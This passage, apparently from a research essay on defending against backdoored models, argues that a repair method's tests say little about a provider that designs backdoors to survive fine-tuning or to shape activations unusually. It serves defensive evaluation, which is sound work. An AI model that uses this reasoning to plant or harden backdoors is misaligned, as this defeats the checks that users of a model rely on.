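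The gap could be larger if the provider expected this defence. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor that affects the activations in an unusual way. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a successful one. If the repair can't remove a backdoor that the platform planted quickly, there is little reason to trust it against one that a provider had months to refine. The most informative test backdoors are those that still work after step 2, since a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning removes can't show whether the repair adds anything.
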